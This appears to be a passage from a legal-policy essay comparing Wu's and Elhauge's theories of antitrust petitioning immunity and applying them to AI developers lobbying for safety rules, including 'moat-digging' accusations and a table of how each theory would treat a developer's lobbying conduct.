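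Under Wu's proposal, honest lobbying would remain protected. A railroad, for example, could support climate laws knowing that they would hurt truckers. Bribes, false statements to agencies and baseless serial filings would lose protection. Wu admits that *Noerr* itself would be a hard case, because creating a false impression of public support is unethical but common in politics.

### Who chose the restriction?

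*Making Sense of Antitrust Petitioning Immunity* (Elhauge, 1992) takes a different approach, keeping the immunity but looking for a principle that explains its limits. It argues that antitrust law should normally apply if the person who chose the restriction stood to profit from reduced competition, but not if that person was financially disinterested and politically accountable. "Accountable" means that the person's authority comes from an election, directly or through a chain of appointments, so it includes judges.

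Sellers who pursue their own profit usually serve the public only if they have to compete, so they should not decide when competition stops. Officials with no money at stake can make that decision because they answer to voters or follow fair procedures. When they do, the lobbyist's greed does not matter. Einer Elhauge had already used this idea to explain state-action immunity in *The Scope of Antitrust Process* (1991).

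Elhauge's theory explains several decisions well. The Secretary of Labor in *Pennington* gained nothing by shutting out small mines, so the companies that lobbied him were immune. In *Continental Ore*, Canada's wartime buyer belonged to a company that profited from excluding its competitor, and its official appointment did not make it immune. The steel makers in *Allied Tube* and the lawyers in *Trial Lawyers* profited from the restrictions they imposed, so their sincere political aims did not protect them. The boycotters in *Claiborne Hardware* had nothing to gain from weaker competition among merchants, and their boycott was protected. *North Carolina Dental* is probably the best evidence for the theory, because the Supreme Court decided it 23 years after Elhauge wrote. Practising dentists controlled the state dental board, and the Court denied it immunity despite its official status.

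Elhauge's focus on financial interest fits *Noerr* less well. The railroads' publicity lost the truckers customers regardless of what Pennsylvania decided, and the railroads had a financial interest in running it. Elhauge therefore needs a further rule for harm that lobbying causes directly. A company is immune for that harm if it comes from the lobbying itself rather than a separate activity, if the lobbying follows the rules of the place where it happens, and if it involves no market behaviour such as fixing prices or refusing to deal. This rule gives the right answer in *Noerr*, but it means that financial interest alone no longer decides the case.

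The further rule also explains *California Motor Transport*. The truckers had won 21 of 40 proceedings, so they were not just pretending to want the government's help. Elhauge thinks they lost their immunity because courts and tribunals forbid people to file regardless of the merits. No such rule applies in politics, where campaigners for women's suffrage lost for decades before they won.

The theory fits later law on lawsuits less well. Elhauge would have denied immunity to a company with market power that sued only to hurt a rival through the lawsuit itself and would have sued even with no chance of winning. A year later, in *Professional Real Estate Investors*, the Supreme Court protected every lawsuit with a realistic chance of success, whatever the motive.

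This theory conflicts with case law most clearly on bribery. A bribed official has a financial interest, so under the theory neither the official nor the briber should be immune. Scalia rejected a bribery exception in *Omni*, though Elhauge points out that nobody had proved a bribe in that case. Elhauge treats campaign contributions differently because they are legal and help politicians stay in office without making them rich.

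### Can judges police political honesty?

Black defended the immunity partly because the people with the most at stake often know the most about an industry. An AI developer, for instance, may be the only company that has tested its newest model before release. Wu can accept that argument because his rule would still protect self-interested companies when they give a legislature accurate information, and lies do not help a legislature govern.

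Elhauge agrees that lies have no value, but fears that letting judges punish them would do more damage than the lies do. Political claims often rest on disputed predictions. Landlords and tenants, for example, might accuse each other of lying about the effects of rent control. Even if most economists sided with the landlords, Elhauge would not want a jury to settle the question by awarding treble damages. A claim that the next generation of AI models could help terrorists is at least as hard to judge. Elhauge also points to the trial in *Noerr*, where the judge condemned only one side for tactics both had used.

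He adds that a company that lobbies for its whole industry pays the full cost but shares the benefit, so a small legal risk may persuade it to leave the lobbying to others. Advertisers usually keep the profits from their advertising, so they are harder to deter. This is a good argument for protecting small developers that lobby through an association, but it is weaker for a large developer that expects to gain a great deal from a particular rule.

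A test based on motive would create further problems. A plaintiff can easily allege a bad motive, and the company being sued controls most of the evidence that could disprove it. Elhauge also expects judges to trust some groups more than others, for example by assuming that professionals can rise above self-interest when other people cannot. In an AI case, a judge might believe a company founded to promote safety and doubt a competitor that made the same request.

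Another objection to the immunity comes from research on interest groups. A few companies that each stand to gain millions can organise more easily than millions of customers who each lose a few dollars. The law professor John Wiley would have let courts strike down inefficient rules that came from this kind of influence, but he would not have made the lobbyists pay damages. Elhauge answers that a court cannot say a group has too much influence unless it knows how much is right. The usual measure is economic efficiency, but Congress never required every law to be efficient. The same groups can also afford more lawsuits and better lawyers. Judges may be insulated from interest-group pressure, but he does not think this makes their personal views a better guide to what the public wants.

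That is a strong reply to Wiley but not to Wu, because most of the conduct Wu wants to reach is already illegal. Elhauge himself says that antitrust liability would not deter much legitimate speech if it covered only conduct that a valid law already forbids. He would remove immunity for the direct harm from such conduct, partly because the profit from shutting out a competitor can outweigh the ordinary penalties. Elhauge and Wu disagree mainly about losses caused by an official decision that a company got by lying. Elhauge would usually keep immunity for those losses, while Wu would not.

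Noah's *Sham Petitioning as a Threat to the Integrity of the Regulatory Process* examines companies that misuse agency procedures to keep competitors out. It concludes that antitrust law works badly against them because the constitutional right to petition is so broad, which is a reason to expect less from either reform. Wu's proposal would leave that right in place.

### Are AI developers "moat-digging"?

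Criticism of AI developers first focused on the cost of regulation. The Dallas Express reported that in 2025 Gail Slater, who then led the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, warned that premature rules can exclude innovative start-ups and entrench companies that can afford to comply. That October David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that regulation ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control.

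Amodei answered later that month by pointing to SB 53's revenue threshold. He added that Anthropic had no reason to harm start-ups because they were among its most important customers.

By autumn 2026 the dispute had shifted to the companies' request for an antitrust exemption, which some senators had tried to add to the annual defence bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Law360 reported that the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to shield the companies from competitors. FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson and the commentators Hanley and Rao also doubted the companies' sincerity. Other critics said the safety campaign would sideline American companies that favour more open-source models (Hallas 2026, *Big Tech is leading AI safety guardrail calls*).

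Under the current state laws, the revenue and computing thresholds are a good answer to the complaint about start-ups, but a legislature can lower them later. The trade associations opposing SB 53, not Anthropic, wanted the bill to cover small developers with powerful models.

Thresholds help companies much less if they release open models, which anyone can download. Suppose a law required every developer to be able to withdraw a dangerous model after release. A company that runs its model only on its own servers could switch it off, but one that had let the public download its model could not withdraw it, whatever the company's size. The rule might still be worth having, but the burden would depend more on a company's business model than on its revenue.

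If only the leading companies slowed down, outsiders would have more time to catch up, and customers would be the main losers. That makes "moat-digging" a slightly odd description of a coordinated slowdown. The description fits better if the leaders also persuade the government to hold back everyone else, or use their permission to cooperate to set conditions that newcomers cannot meet.

Supporters of regulation also have reasons that do not depend on profit, such as Anthropic's concern that competition could erode safety programmes. A catastrophe could hurt people who never bought anything from an AI company, and customers have little reason to pay for those people's protection. A company can believe these arguments and still profit, like the steel company in *Allied Tube*, from the trouble a rule causes its rivals. A legislature should therefore ask whether the rule reduces the danger at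 a reasonable cost, which it can do without knowing the company's motives.

### What the reforms would change for a developer

Suppose a large AI developer asks Congress to make all its major competitors follow its own safety framework. The table compares the developer's protection from antitrust claims under current law and under the two theories.

| What the developer does | Current law | Wu | Elhauge |
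|---|---|---|---|
| Argues honestly for the law, hoping it will burden rivals | Immune | Protected by the First Amendment | Immune |
| Pays a front group to make accurate arguments without revealing who funds it | Immune | Uncertain | Immune if lobbying law allows it |
| Knowingly gives Congress false test results | Immune | Probably unprotected | Immune for harm the law causes |
| Gives an agency false results that the agency cannot check | Depends on the proceeding and the court | Unprotected | Possibly not immune, because the agency has left the facts to the developer |
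| Bribes the only official who decides | Immune under *Omni*'s reasoning | Unprotected | Not immune |

Wu's reform would affect an honest developer mainly by raising the cost of lawsuits. If judges had to consider the antitrust violation before the First Amendment, they might let a rival demand internal emails that the developer can now often keep private by winning early. Even if the immunity were abolished, to win, the rival would still have to prove that a lie changed Congress's decision, an inquiry the Ninth Circuit refused to make in *Sessions*.

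The reform could also give an honest letter to the European Union less protection than the same letter to Congress, because the First Amendment may not cover requests to foreign governments.

Under Elhauge's theory, the developer should pay more attention to who will control the rule after it passes. If Congress writes the safety threshold into the statute, the developer is immune even if Congress copies the developer's text. If the statute requires everyone to follow whatever threshold a committee of large developers later adopts, the committee's members would profit from the restriction they choose, so their choice should be subject to antitrust review.

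Under Wiley's proposal, a court could invalidate a law that even a completely honest developer had lobbied for, though the developer would not owe damages. To decide whether the law was inefficient, a judge would have to compare its compliance costs with the value of preventing a catastrophe whose probability nobody knows. Legislators have to make the same guess, but voters who dislike the result can remove them.
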